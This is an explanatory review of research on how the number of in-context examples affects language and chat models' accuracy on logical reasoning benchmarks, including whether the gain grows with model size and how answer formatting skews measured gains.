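# How the number of in-context examples affects chat models' accuracy on logical reasoning, and whether the gain grows with model size

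## The question, the terms and where the claim came from

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved problems in the prompt before the one that needs an answer, and the model continues in the same manner. The examples affect the model's output only while they are in the prompt. They don't change its parameters, the internal numbers set during training. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

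Few-shot prompting became common practice with GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. The practice came with a claim that larger models gain more from examples. The evidence came from models trained only to continue text, and very little of it came from logic problems. Most people now use chat models, which have had further training, and it isn't obvious that the claim holds for them.

### One problem, two prompts

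Here is a small deduction problem. The nouns are invented, so general knowledge is no help.

> Decide whether the statement is true or false.
>
> Every plonk is a drell. No drell is purple. Max is a plonk. Statement: Max is purple. Answer:

This is a zero-shot prompt: an instruction and a problem, with no example. (The answer is false. Max is a plonk, therefore a drell, and no drell is purple.) A 2-shot prompt for the same problem looks like this:

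> Decide whether the statement is true or false.
>
> Every tarn is a velk. Every velk is striped. Ada is a tarn. Statement: Ada is striped. Answer: true
>
> Every bram is a fosk. No fosk is heavy. Ivo is a bram. Statement: Ivo is heavy. Answer: false
>
> Every plonk is a drell. No drell is purple. Max is a plonk. Statement: Max is purple. Answer:

An example (many papers write "demonstration" or "exemplar") is a solved problem placed before the test question, and a k-shot prompt has k examples. The two examples above show both the kind of deduction involved and that the answer should be a single lower-case word, so a rise in accuracy could come from either.

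Examples can also include the reasoning that leads to the answer. The first one might end with "Ada is a tarn, so Ada is a velk. Every velk is striped, so Ada is striped. Answer: true". Written intermediate steps like these are called a chain of thought, whether they appear in an example or in the model's own output.

A chat model's input is a conversation in which user messages alternate with the model's replies, so an experimenter can present the examples in two ways. One is to paste the whole 2-shot prompt into a single user message. The other is to present the examples as earlier turns, with the Ada problem as a user message and "true" as the reply, then the Ivo problem and "false", and finally the Max problem as the newest message. The model never wrote those replies, but in the input they look just like its own. Accuracy may differ between the two arrangements because the input differs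 even when the words are the same, so a comparison across numbers of examples should use the same arrangement throughout.

### Three kinds of model

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. A chat model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions in a conversation. A reasoning model is a chat model whose additional training leads it to write out its reasoning at length before answering.

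Base, chat and reasoning models differ most when given a zero-shot prompt. A base model has had no special training in following instructions, and may well continue a logic puzzle with another logic puzzle. A chat model has had a lot of that training, and a reasoning model will usually produce a chain of thought without being asked.

### What counts as a gain

Write A(k, N) for the accuracy of a model with N parameters when the prompt holds k examples, that is, the share of test questions it answers correctly. The gain from k examples is then

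gain(k, N) = A(k, N) − A(0, N)

for the same model on the same questions. A model that gets 60 of 100 problems right with no examples and 72 right with four has a gain of 12 percentage points. Gains can be negative. Plotting A(k, N) against k gives the model's shot curve.

To compare two sizes, subtract the smaller model's gain from the larger model's. The result is the size interaction, and the claim about size is that it comes out positive. Rearranging the terms gives

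[A(k, large) − A(k, small)] − [A(0, large) − A(0, small)]

so "larger models gain more from examples" and "few-shot accuracy rises faster with size than zero-shot accuracy" are the same claim. It also means that anything which moves zero-shot accuracy moves the gain, even if few-shot accuracy stays put.

Zero-shot accuracy depends a lot on answer extraction, the rule or program that reads a final answer out of the model's text. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) took the first piece of text that fitted the expected format, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. It also ran its zero-shot tests with two closing phrases to draw the answer out. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, accuracy was 12.8% with one phrase and 53.8% with the other. Guessing would get about half right,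 so the lower figure can hardly be a measure of reasoning. This report therefore uses a separate number, the readable-answer rate, which is the share of outputs from which extraction recovers any answer.

### The tests

Five tests of logical reasoning come up again and again in this field.

- **PrOntoQA** consists of synthetic deduction problems much like the one about Max. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generated each question from a small artificial world written in first-order logic, the formal language of "all", "some", "not" and "if". A program can therefore turn a model's chain of thought back into a formal proof and check the steps as well as the verdict. With GPT-3 and InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of it, they found that single steps were mostly sound. The trouble came when several valid steps were open and the model had to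 explore them systematically.
- **ProofWriter** is also synthetic. Each problem gives a list of facts and if-then rules in simple English and asks whether a statement follows. The number of steps in the proof sets the difficulty.
- **FOLIO** uses premises and conclusions that people wrote in ordinary English, each with a translation into first-order logic. The answer is true, false or uncertain.
- **Logical Deduction** has ordering puzzles. A few clues fix the order of three, five or seven objects, such as books on a shelf, and the model picks the statement that must hold.
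- **AR-LSAT** takes its puzzles from the US law-school admission test: seating plans and schedules under a set of constraints, with five answer options.

Accuracy from pure guessing depends on the benchmark, ranging from about a half on true-or-false questions to a fifth on AR-LSAT. If a model is guessing both with and without examples, its gain is near zero, and we learn little about how it would use examples on problems it could solve.

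### GPT-3 and the claim about size

The claim goes back to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They trained eight base models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. They tested each with no examples (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as fit into the model's input, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size and few-shot accuracy rose faster. They wrote that the gap "often grows" with size, "perhaps suggesting that larger models are more proficient meta-learners", and warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

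The task-by-task scores seem to support the caution. The table below shows six rows from the appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, with the zero-shot score, the few-shot score and the gain in brackets.

| Task | 125 million | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (average of eight language tasks) | 40.6 → 50.2 (+9.6) | 54.4 → 66.9 (+12.5) | 58.2 → 73.2 (+15.0) |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.0 → 0.1 (+0.1) | 0.9 → 27.3 (+26.4) | 8.3 → 67.2 (+58.9) |
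| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 4.2 → 7.0 (+2.8) | 41.8 → 57.5 (+15.7) | 64.3 → 71.2 (+6.9) |
| Two-digit addition | 0.7 → 2.0 (+1.3) | 15.4 → 55.5 (+40.1) | 76.9 → 100.0 (+23.1) |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 47.7 → 52.3 (+4.6) | 62.8 → 60.6 (−2.2) | 63.5 → 72.9 (+9.4) |
| ANLI, round 3 (a harder task of the same kind) | 33.6 → 35.0 (+1.4) | 34.4 → 34.5 (+0.1) | 34.5 → 40.2 (+5.7) |

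The gain from in-context examples grows most sharply with model size on the symbol task. On TriviaQA and addition, the gain shrinks between 13 and 175 billion parameters. For addition, this is because a model that already scores 76.9 can't gain more than 23.1 points.

One of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, a yes-or-no question about word meanings, has a zero-shot score of exactly 0.00 at every model size, though random guessing would score 50. This is surely a scoring or formatting failure. Without that task, the gain shrinks to about 4 points for the smallest model and 9 for the largest. The largest model still gains more, but a good part of each original gain did not come from learning from examples.

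RTE and ANLI are the closest of the six to logical reasoning, and they give the claim little support. On ANLI, every model below 175 billion parameters stayed at the guessing rate of about 33%, with or without examples. The largest model gained 5.7 points with examples. Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation of a score on this test at 1.2, so the gain is probably real, but a jump in only the largest model doesn't establish that the gain grows with size.

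Two features of the method matter when applying these numbers to chat models. On multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so there was no written answer to misread. Where a task had separate development data, they tried several values of k on that data and reported results for the best one, so a "few-shot" score often reflects a number of examples chosen because it worked well.

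The zero-shot and few-shot prompts didn't always match, either. For LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, only the few-shot prompt was a fill-in-the-blank exercise. From zero-shot to few-shot, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 22.0%, while the largest model's rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. That is a huge interaction with model size, but it partly reflects whether a model can pick up an unfamiliar layout.

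### Chain-of-thought examples

Two years later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made a stronger version of the claim in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight worked examples for arithmetic word problems and compared them with the same examples without the working. They tested both versions on several families of models, including Google's LaMDA (422 million to 137 billion parameters) and PaLM (8 to 540 billion). The working helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and did worse than with examples that gave only the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, including the working raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 17.9% to 56.9%.

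They also tested whether the reasoning steps mattered by using examples that replaced the steps with a row of dots or put them after the answer. Accuracy was about the same as with examples that gave only the answer.

Strictly, this isn't evidence that large models gain more from examples, though people often cite it as such. Both prompts contained examples, so the experiment measured the effect of adding working to them. Kojima and colleagues noticed that the paper reported no zero-shot scores, A(0, N), and supplied the missing comparison. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then fed its text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and read off the result. This method is called zero-shot chain of thought because the model writes out steps without seeing any examples in the prompt.

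On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, an InstructGPT model scored 17.7% when asked for the answer directly, 78.7% with the added sentence, and 93.0% with eight worked examples. The eight examples therefore gained 75 points over the direct prompt, but the five-word sentence alone gained 61, leaving a difference of 14. The sentence also helped, though less, on two tasks closer to logic. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 52.4% at tracking three objects through a series of swaps, and from 49.3% to 67.5% at working out dates. Small models gained nothing from the sentence, much as they had gained nothing from worked examples.

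By then the pattern was called emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which a technique had no effect or did harm below some model size and helped above it. They listed chain-of-thought examples as helping with word problems from 68 billion parameters in LaMDA, and zero-shot chain of thought as helping from 175 billion in GPT-3. They cautioned that such thresholds aren't fixed properties of an ability and that better training data could lower them, so the 2022 figures may not apply to current models.

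### Why chat models might differ

Chat training directly affects a model's accuracy with no examples, which is the baseline subtracted when measuring the gain from examples. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives early evidence of this. It describes FLAN, a base model of 137 billion parameters that was trained further on about 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. FLAN wasn't a chat model in the present sense, but its training was of the same kind. On types of task excluded from this training, FLAN with no examples beat GPT-3 with no examples on 20 of 25 datasets. On several, including RTE and ANLI, FLAN with no examples also beat GPT-3 *with* examples by a wide margin.

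Instruction training raised zero-shot accuracy on new tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it for those with 8 billion or fewer. If few-shot accuracy had stayed the same, the gain from examples would have shrunk in the large models and grown in the small ones. That would weaken the pattern seen in GPT-3 and could even reverse it. Few-shot accuracy surely did change, so this is only an argument about what could happen. But it means that a gain that grows with size in base models might not do so in chat models.

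Adding up to 16 examples still improved FLAN's results in every group of tasks, most of all where the answers were long or complex, perhaps because the examples made the output format clearer. If examples now help mainly by clarifying the format, the gain should be small on a true-or-false logic problem, where one line of instruction can tell a chat model the format. Worked examples also have less to add if a chat model already writes out its steps without being asked.

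The claim that larger models gain more combines three questions. The first is the shape of the shot curve, meaning whether accuracy keeps rising as examples are added, levels off after the first few, or falls. The second is what causes the gain. The same ten-point gain could come from more readable answers, from the model writing out its steps, or from something it learned about the logic itself. Researchers call it elicitation when the prompt only brings out an ability the model already had. The third is how the gain depends on model size. Only measurements on chat models can settle this, and the result is hard to interpret without some answer to the other two questions.

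## How accuracy changes as examples are added

On logic problems, measured accuracy often changes quite differently from what theory predicts as examples are added. In theory, the first few examples help most and later ones add little, which is also what people who write few-shot prompts tend to assume. The same theoretical argument implies that a model that already understands the task has little to gain from examples.

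### Why returns should diminish

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) treat the use of examples as Bayesian inference, which means starting with a probability for each hypothesis and updating it as evidence comes in. A model trained to continue text gets better at it by inferring what kind of document it is continuing. In short biographies, for instance, a nationality usually follows the name. When a prompt states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. No biography looks like this prompt, but the model has seen nationalities follow names in training. On this account, the examples help the model identify a task it already knows rather than teach it a new one.

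Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the intended task by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the example is under the intended task than under an alternative reading of the prompt. Suppose a model initially gives the intended task a probability of 0.20 and the alternative 0.80, so the odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. If every example has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds are 2.5 after one example, 25 after two and 250 after three. The corresponding probabilities are 0.71, 0.96 and 0.996. The third example is as informative as the first, but it raises the probability much less because the probability is already close to 1.

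Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula for the whole curve. With only two candidate tasks, the probability of a correct answer after n examples is

(P₊ⁿ⁺¹ρ₊ + P₋ⁿ⁺¹ρ₋) / (P₊ⁿρ₊ + P₋ⁿρ₋)

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the starting probabilities (priors) of the intended task and the alternative, and P₊ and P₋ are the chances of producing the correct answer under each. The formula averages P₊ and P₋, weighting each by the probability of its task given the examples. The likelihood ratio is P₊/P₋, so P₊ = 0.8 and P₋ = 0.08 give the ratio of 10 used above.

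| Examples | Intended task, prior 0.20 | Correct answer | Intended task, prior 0.70 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.996 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.9996 | 0.80 |

With the lower prior, the total gain from three examples is 57 percentage points, 37 of which come from the first example. With a prior of 0.70, the total gain is only 22 points, because the model starts almost exactly where the lower-prior model is after one example. Chat training and clear instructions could both raise the prior, since both make the model more likely to interpret the prompt as intended.

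Neither model's accuracy exceeds 0.8, however many examples the prompt contains, because 0.8 is its accuracy when it has fully identified the task. On a logic benchmark, this ceiling depends on how well the model reasons. If it can't follow a six-step deduction, more examples showing that the task is deduction won't help much.

Even in theory, the first example doesn't always help the most. If the prior is 0.001 and the ratio is still 10, the probability of the intended task is 0.01 after one example, 0.09 after two, 0.50 after three and 0.91 after four. Someone who tested only one or two examples would wrongly conclude that adding examples has little effect.

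### How well the theory holds up

Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows without limit. The proof holds only if each example gives enough evidence for the intended task over other tasks to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's unusual layout. Few-shot prompts place sentences about unrelated people one after another, which rarely happens in ordinary documents.

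To test the idea, Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text generated by a mixture of simple random processes, each representing a task. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In some settings, though, zero-shot prompts did better than few-shot ones.

Arora and colleagues then trained small models with GPT-2's architecture on text of the same kind, and compared their Bayesian formula with three others that have no Bayesian interpretation. All four fitted the complete curves about equally well, with normalised errors of about 0.027 to 0.028. When they fitted the formulas to only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error, at 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best, a power law. They report that the Bayesian formula also predicts the behaviour of real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters.

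A good fit doesn't prove that the models are doing Bayesian inference, since other formulas fit nearly as well. Work described in *AutoElicit* (2024) also gives evidence against it by showing that language models violate the martingale property. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, its current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing one more item, so its forecasts can't drift in a predictable direction.

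A more practical problem for logic benchmarks is that Arora and colleagues' formula assumes every example provides the same amount of evidence. They allow for stronger or weaker updates by multiplying n by a constant fitted to the data. Under that assumption, the predicted curve can rise or level off but never fall, whereas measured curves on logic problems fall quite often.

### Zero to five examples on LogiNumSynth

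*LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) gives the most detailed curves of chat models' accuracy on logic problems as examples are added. The problems are generated by a program of the same name and combine if-then rules with arithmetic. Each describes an invented world in which named individuals have numerical attributes and relationships to one another, and the model has to work out the value of one attribute. In one easy problem, the facts and rules establish that Ed "stacks" Claresta. It follows from a second rule that Ed "hampers" Claresta, and a third rule then sets Ed's value for "reported" by multiplying a given number, 3, by 9 and adding 9, which makes the answer 36.

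Liu and colleagues made four datasets of 500 problems each, one for each combination of easy or hard logic with easy or hard arithmetic. Easy logic takes one to three steps, with one condition per rule. Hard logic takes four to six steps, with two or three conditions per rule. Easy arithmetic uses numbers from 1 to 10. Hard arithmetic uses numbers from −100 to 100 and can require combining two calculations, for example by taking the larger result. Each problem has 15 facts and 15 rules, many of them irrelevant to the question. The answer is a number, so a model can rarely get it right by guessing.

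The researchers tested six models with zero to five examples and asked for written reasoning in every case. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.5 | 17.1 | 13.0 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 38.0 | 47.3 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 48.4 |
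| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 55.8 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 52.9 | 54.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14.7B) | 84.0 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 83.8 |

Accuracy follows no common trend across the six models, and there is no sign of an early rise that levels off. Of the 30 few-shot averages, 26 are below the same model's zero-shot average, and the largest gain is 2 points. Accuracy averaged over the six models is lowest with one example, falling from 52.2% to 48.4%, and then recovers to about 50% or 51% as more are added. Each figure is based on 2,000 problems, so the choice of problems alone produces a standard error of about one point, and small differences mean little. Qwen3-8B's drop of more than 10 points with one example is far too large for this error to explain.

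The averages also hide large movements in opposite directions. Here is Qwen3-8B on each dataset:

| Dataset | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy logic, easy arithmetic | 90.8 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| Easy logic, hard arithmetic | 60.8 | 56.8 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 62.0 | 81.6 |
| Hard logic, easy arithmetic | 31.4 | 5.8 | 13.6 | 23.0 | 9.8 | 12.8 |
| Hard logic, hard arithmetic | 11.4 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

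With five examples, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rises by almost 21 points on problems with easy logic and hard arithmetic, and falls by almost 19 points on problems with hard logic and easy arithmetic. A single example cuts its accuracy on the second type from 31.4% to 5.8%. Its average accuracy is nearly the same with five examples as with none, but only because the gains and losses cancel.

Other models don't share this pattern. Qwen3-32B does slightly better with five examples on both hard-logic sets but about 7 points worse on both easy-logic sets. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, improves from 14.0% to 25.8% on hard logic with easy arithmetic, one of the few clear gains.

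Some of the rises and falls in accuracy probably come from which examples were in the prompt. On easy logic with hard arithmetic, Qwen3-8B scores 79.8% with three examples, 62.0% with four and 81.6% with five, and the number of examples alone is unlikely to explain that drop. Liu and colleagues report one score per setting and no repeats with different examples, so the effect of the number of examples can't be separated from the effect of which ones were chosen.

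Their zero-shot prompt already explains what facts and rules are, asks for step-by-step reasoning and prescribes a layout for the closing summary. It also includes a sample summary, with three reasoning steps followed by a boxed answer. The sample isn't a solved problem (its last step arrives at 15, but its boxed answer is 37), so a model can hardly learn reasoning from it, though it does show the format. In Bayesian terms, the prior is already high at k = 0, so the theory would predict a nearly flat curve. This prediction fits Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus fairly well but doesn't explain the falls in accuracy.

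Liu and colleagues also scored the reasoning by comparing the steps in each model's summary with the correct derivation. With five examples, Qwen3-8B's reasoning score rose from 26.7% to 37.8%, though its answers got no better, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 7.5% to 4.0%. A higher score may partly reflect a tidier summary, because the scoring program has to extract the steps from the model's text.

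The paper's explanation is that examples can guide a model but can also distract it when the problems are complex. Its broader comparison of zero and three examples across 29 models also found little effect overall.

### Other logic benchmarks

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*. They tested four models on four logic benchmarks, using direct questions, requests for a chain of thought, and few-shot prompts. Two of the benchmarks, FOLIO and PrOntoQA, were mentioned earlier. The other two are FLD, which consists of synthetic deductions that need up to 19 steps, and Multi-LogiEval, which covers several kinds of inference, here in chains of four or five steps. The table shows accuracy with the direct question, then with examples, and the gain in brackets.

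| Model | FLD | FOLIO | Multi-LogiEval | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0 → 58.3 (+5.3) | 72.4 → 74.4 (+2.0) | 71.0 → 84.4 (+13.4) | 98.8 → 99.0 (+0.2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.2 → 77.3 (+0.1) | 75.9 → 81.8 (+5.9) | 81.8 → 84.6 (+2.8) | 100 → 99.4 (−0.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7 → 41.0 (+9.3) | 54.7 → 46.5 (−8.2) | 40.5 → 59.4 (+18.9) | 64.6 → 48.9 (−15.7) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.6 → 53.2 (+6.6) | 61.1 → 68.5 (+7.4) | 37.0 → 61.3 (+24.3) | 90.6 → 91.1 (+0.5) |

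Examples raised accuracy in 13 of the 16 cases. Accuracy was also higher with examples than with a request for a chain of thought in 12 of the 16, though Zhou and colleagues describe few-shot prompting as "consistently" better. Their explanation is that models reason step by step on logic questions anyway, so asking them to do so adds little, while a worked example gives them a procedure to follow.

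The two largest gains, by Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on Multi-LogiEval, may not reflect better reasoning. The benchmark's questions have two possible answers, so guessing should get about half of them right, but without examples these models scored only 37.0% and 40.5%. A model that does worse than guessing either leans heavily towards one wrong answer or gives answers that the scoring can't parse, and examples could correct both problems without improving its logic. GPT-4o's 13-point gain on the same benchmark started from 71.0%, so it is stronger evidence that examples improved reasoning.

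Llama-3.1-8B is the main exception. Adding examples lowered its accuracy on PrOntoQA from 64.6% to 48.9%, which is no better than guessing on true-or-false questions, but raised it by 9 points on FLD, another synthetic deduction benchmark. So examples can help or hurt the same model, even on broadly similar problems.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, found that adding examples slightly reduced accuracy. They tested fourteen models on 40 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers". They also tested three variants of each syllogism, made by using nonsense words, swapping the premises, or both. The models judged whether each conclusion followed, at three settings of temperature, which controls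 how random the output is. The 4-shot prompt had two valid and two invalid arguments, and in one of the four, the plausibility of the conclusion conflicted with the logic.

Average accuracy fell from 82.7% with no examples to 79.1% with four. With one example, accuracy differed from the no-example result by about half a point, which was not statistically significant. Every prompt already explained the task and asked for the single word "correct" or "incorrect", so the examples could add little about the format. Six of the models also averaged above 95% across all prompts and temperatures, so they had almost no room to improve.

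The evidence for a loss with four examples isn't strong. A paired t-test gave p = 0.0165, or 0.0495 after correction for multiple comparisons, but a test across all the prompting methods found no significant difference (p = 0.356). The t-test also counts each of the 14 models three times, once per temperature. Temperature made almost no difference to accuracy, so these 42 measurements are less informative than measurements of 42 separate models would be.

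Out of 6,720 pairs of answers, 786 were right with no examples and wrong with four, and 546 were the reverse. About one answer in five therefore switched between right and wrong, but accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. With one example, about one in eleven switched. Accuracy stays nearly flat as examples are added because most of these changes cancel out.

### Entailment and date problems

Natural language inference is a looser kind of logic task, in which the model decides whether one ordinary sentence follows from another. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three natural language inference datasets, using up to 15 examples. They repeated the few-shot tests with ten random selections of examples, which makes their accuracy curves more reliable than curves from single runs. They took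 the permitted label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so unreadable answers can't have affected the result.

Their abstract suggests that a few examples do as well as many, but their table of best settings is less clear. In 8 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the best score came with eight or more examples, and in 4 it came with just one. Llama-3.1-8B did best with a single example on all three datasets, provided the example was a case of entailment, and on one dataset adding more examples only made it worse. Gemma-2-9B did best with 10 or 15 examples, but the extra examples hardly changed its accuracy.

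The size of the gains fits the Bayesian account fairly well. Dikaios and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. Gemma-2-9B started at 0.80 to 0.89 and gained between 0.01 and 0.02 on the three datasets. Phi-4-mini started at 0.41 to 0.67 and gained between 0.15 and 0.33. These gains are somewhat overstated because they compare the zero-shot score with the best of several few-shot scores on the same questions, but this selection can't explain gains as large as Phi-4-mini's.

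Phi-4-mini's accuracy on MNLI, where the answer is entailment, contradiction or neutral, fell and then rose as examples were added. It scored 0.51 with no examples but did very badly with one to five. With one example, it gave nearly every question the same label. Its scores were erratic at eight examples, and with more than that it caught up with Gemma-2-9B, reaching 0.81 with 15. A researcher who tested only zero, one and five examples would have concluded that examples harm this model.

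Accuracy on questions about dates and times comes closer to the expected pattern, rising steeply with the first few examples and then levelling off. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), Gemma-2-9B answered 12.0% of such questions correctly with no examples, 36.8% with two and 41.4% with eight. This is an average gain of about 12 points for each of the first two examples and less than one for each of the next six. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 10.2% with no examples, 41.0% with two and 51.8% with eight. The few-shot prompts also had fuller instructions than the plainest zero-shot prompt, which may explain part of the first jump but doesn't affect the later levelling off. Mistral's accuracy was almost the same with four examples (36.0%) as with eight (35.8%).

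The date questions had very low starting scores and came with examples matched to each type of task, which both made a steep early rise more likely. Calendar arithmetic also depends on conventions that a single example can show, such as whether to count the first day, while deduction problems with clearly stated rules have fewer of these.

Performance can also level off on one measure while still improving on another. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) had models grade how difficult texts are to read, which isn't a logic task. The correlation between the models' ranking and the correct one rose from 0.603 to 0.646 with one example per grade and didn't improve with more, but the share of texts given exactly the right grade kept rising.

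### Hundreds of examples

Until about 2024, limits on input length kept most experiments to a few dozen examples. When those limits rose, Agarwal and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds of examples, which they called many-shot prompting, and found that this could beat using a handful on a range of reasoning tasks. Honda, Murakami and Zhang ran the same benchmarks with GPT-4.1 and found that most of the benefit on mathematics and science had disappeared (*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, 2025).

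Honda and colleagues compared 8 examples with 250 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and with 400 on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and GSM8K. GPT-4.1 didn't improve on any of the three, and overall it did worse. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, which became more common with the longer prompt. This is surprising if the examples are meant to show the format. Honda and colleagues suggest that the length of the input distracts the model from the required format.

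The original version of Gemini 1.5 Pro was no longer available, so they also tried its successor. It scored 86.3% on MATH500 with 8 examples and 82.3% with 400, though the test had only 100 problems. On GSM8K it went from 94.5% to 95.1%, and on GPQA from 57.1% to 56.7%. They argue that recent models already learned this material in training, so eight examples are enough for the models to use it.

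GPT-4.1's average accuracy on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which earlier models had done badly, rose from 87.1% with 8 examples to 91.0% with 100 or 150. However, Honda and colleagues chose these eight because a trial run had shown a gain of more than one point, so the result can't be generalized to the whole collection. Only one of the tasks, evaluating expressions such as "not (True and False)", is formal logic in a strict sense. The others include sorting words and recommending films. Logical Deduction is also in BIG-Bench Hard but wasn't among the eight.

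Honda and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read all 150 examples and write a "cheat sheet", a short summary of the difficult points. With the cheat sheet and just two examples, the model scored 90.0%, almost as much as with all 150, on a prompt about a twentieth as long. Much of the benefit of the 150 examples therefore came from information that could be summarized on a page.

Some of that information concerned the benchmark's conventions. One task asks what a pronoun refers to and expects the answer "ambiguous" if logic alone doesn't settle it. When a sentence mentions a meeting with a director at "their office", common sense suggests the director's office, but the benchmark's correct answer is "ambiguous". Accuracy on this task was consistently lower with the cheat sheet than with the full set of examples. When the researchers replaced the cheat sheet's advice to use knowledge of the world with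 an instruction not to use it, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. A model can learn such a convention from examples and score higher without reasoning any better.

Large numbers of examples should be most useful when the model can learn the rule only from the prompt. A few examples may fit several different rules, so later ones can still add information. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests this by changing the rules of mathematics and having models work out the change from 0 to 512 examples. The benefit of adding examples depended on the model. The strongest models tested, which were reasoning models, kept improving up to about 32 examples. Llama3 8B's accuracy rose to 32.7% but dropped sharply beyond 128 examples. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed no upward trend.

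### When a few examples are enough

A few examples are usually enough when the model can already do the task and the instructions omit only some detail of what the user wants, such as the permitted labels or a convention. One to three well-chosen examples can supply that detail, as with the date questions, and further ones mostly repeat it. If the instructions already supply it, accuracy starts near its maximum and stays there as examples are added. This is probably the case for a strong chat model on a clearly worded true-or-false problem.

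The rule is less reliable when the reasoning is what makes a problem hard. Understanding the task doesn't enable a model to complete a deduction that is beyond its ability, and on LogiNumSynth the examples often lowered accuracy. Long prompts can also reduce accuracy, and they may not bring any benefit. The main exception is a task where the model has to infer the rule from the examples, because stopping at three or four may leave out information it needs.

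Accuracy often changes irregularly as examples are added, so a single few-shot score is weak evidence of how examples affect a model. Phi-4-mini did very poorly on MNLI with five examples and very well with 15. Qwen3-8B lost 18 points on one dataset between three examples and four, then regained them at five. It would be best to check that a bend in the curve recurs with a different selection of examples before interpreting it.

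## How examples fix the output format

Examples can raise measured accuracy without improving reasoning. A scoring program can only credit answers it can parse, and examples often make a model's answers easier to parse by showing the expected format. On some benchmarks, this accounts for most of the gain.

### Two factors in one score

When unreadable outputs count as wrong, accuracy is a product:

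accuracy = readable-answer rate × accuracy among readable answers

The table shows how this works for two imaginary models, with no examples and with four.

| Model | Examples | Readable-answer rate | Accuracy among readable answers | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0.60 | 50% | 30.0% |
| Small | 4 | 0.98 | 50% | 49.0% |
| Large | 0 | 0.95 | 80% | 76.0% |
| Large | 4 | 0.99 | 80% | 79.2% |

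Examples raise the small model's accuracy by 19 percentage points and the large model's by 3.2. Both gains come from more answers being readable, not from better reasoning, since accuracy among readable answers stays the same. The size interaction of 3.2 − 19 = −15.8 points therefore reflects formatting, although it looks like strong evidence that smaller models learn more from examples.

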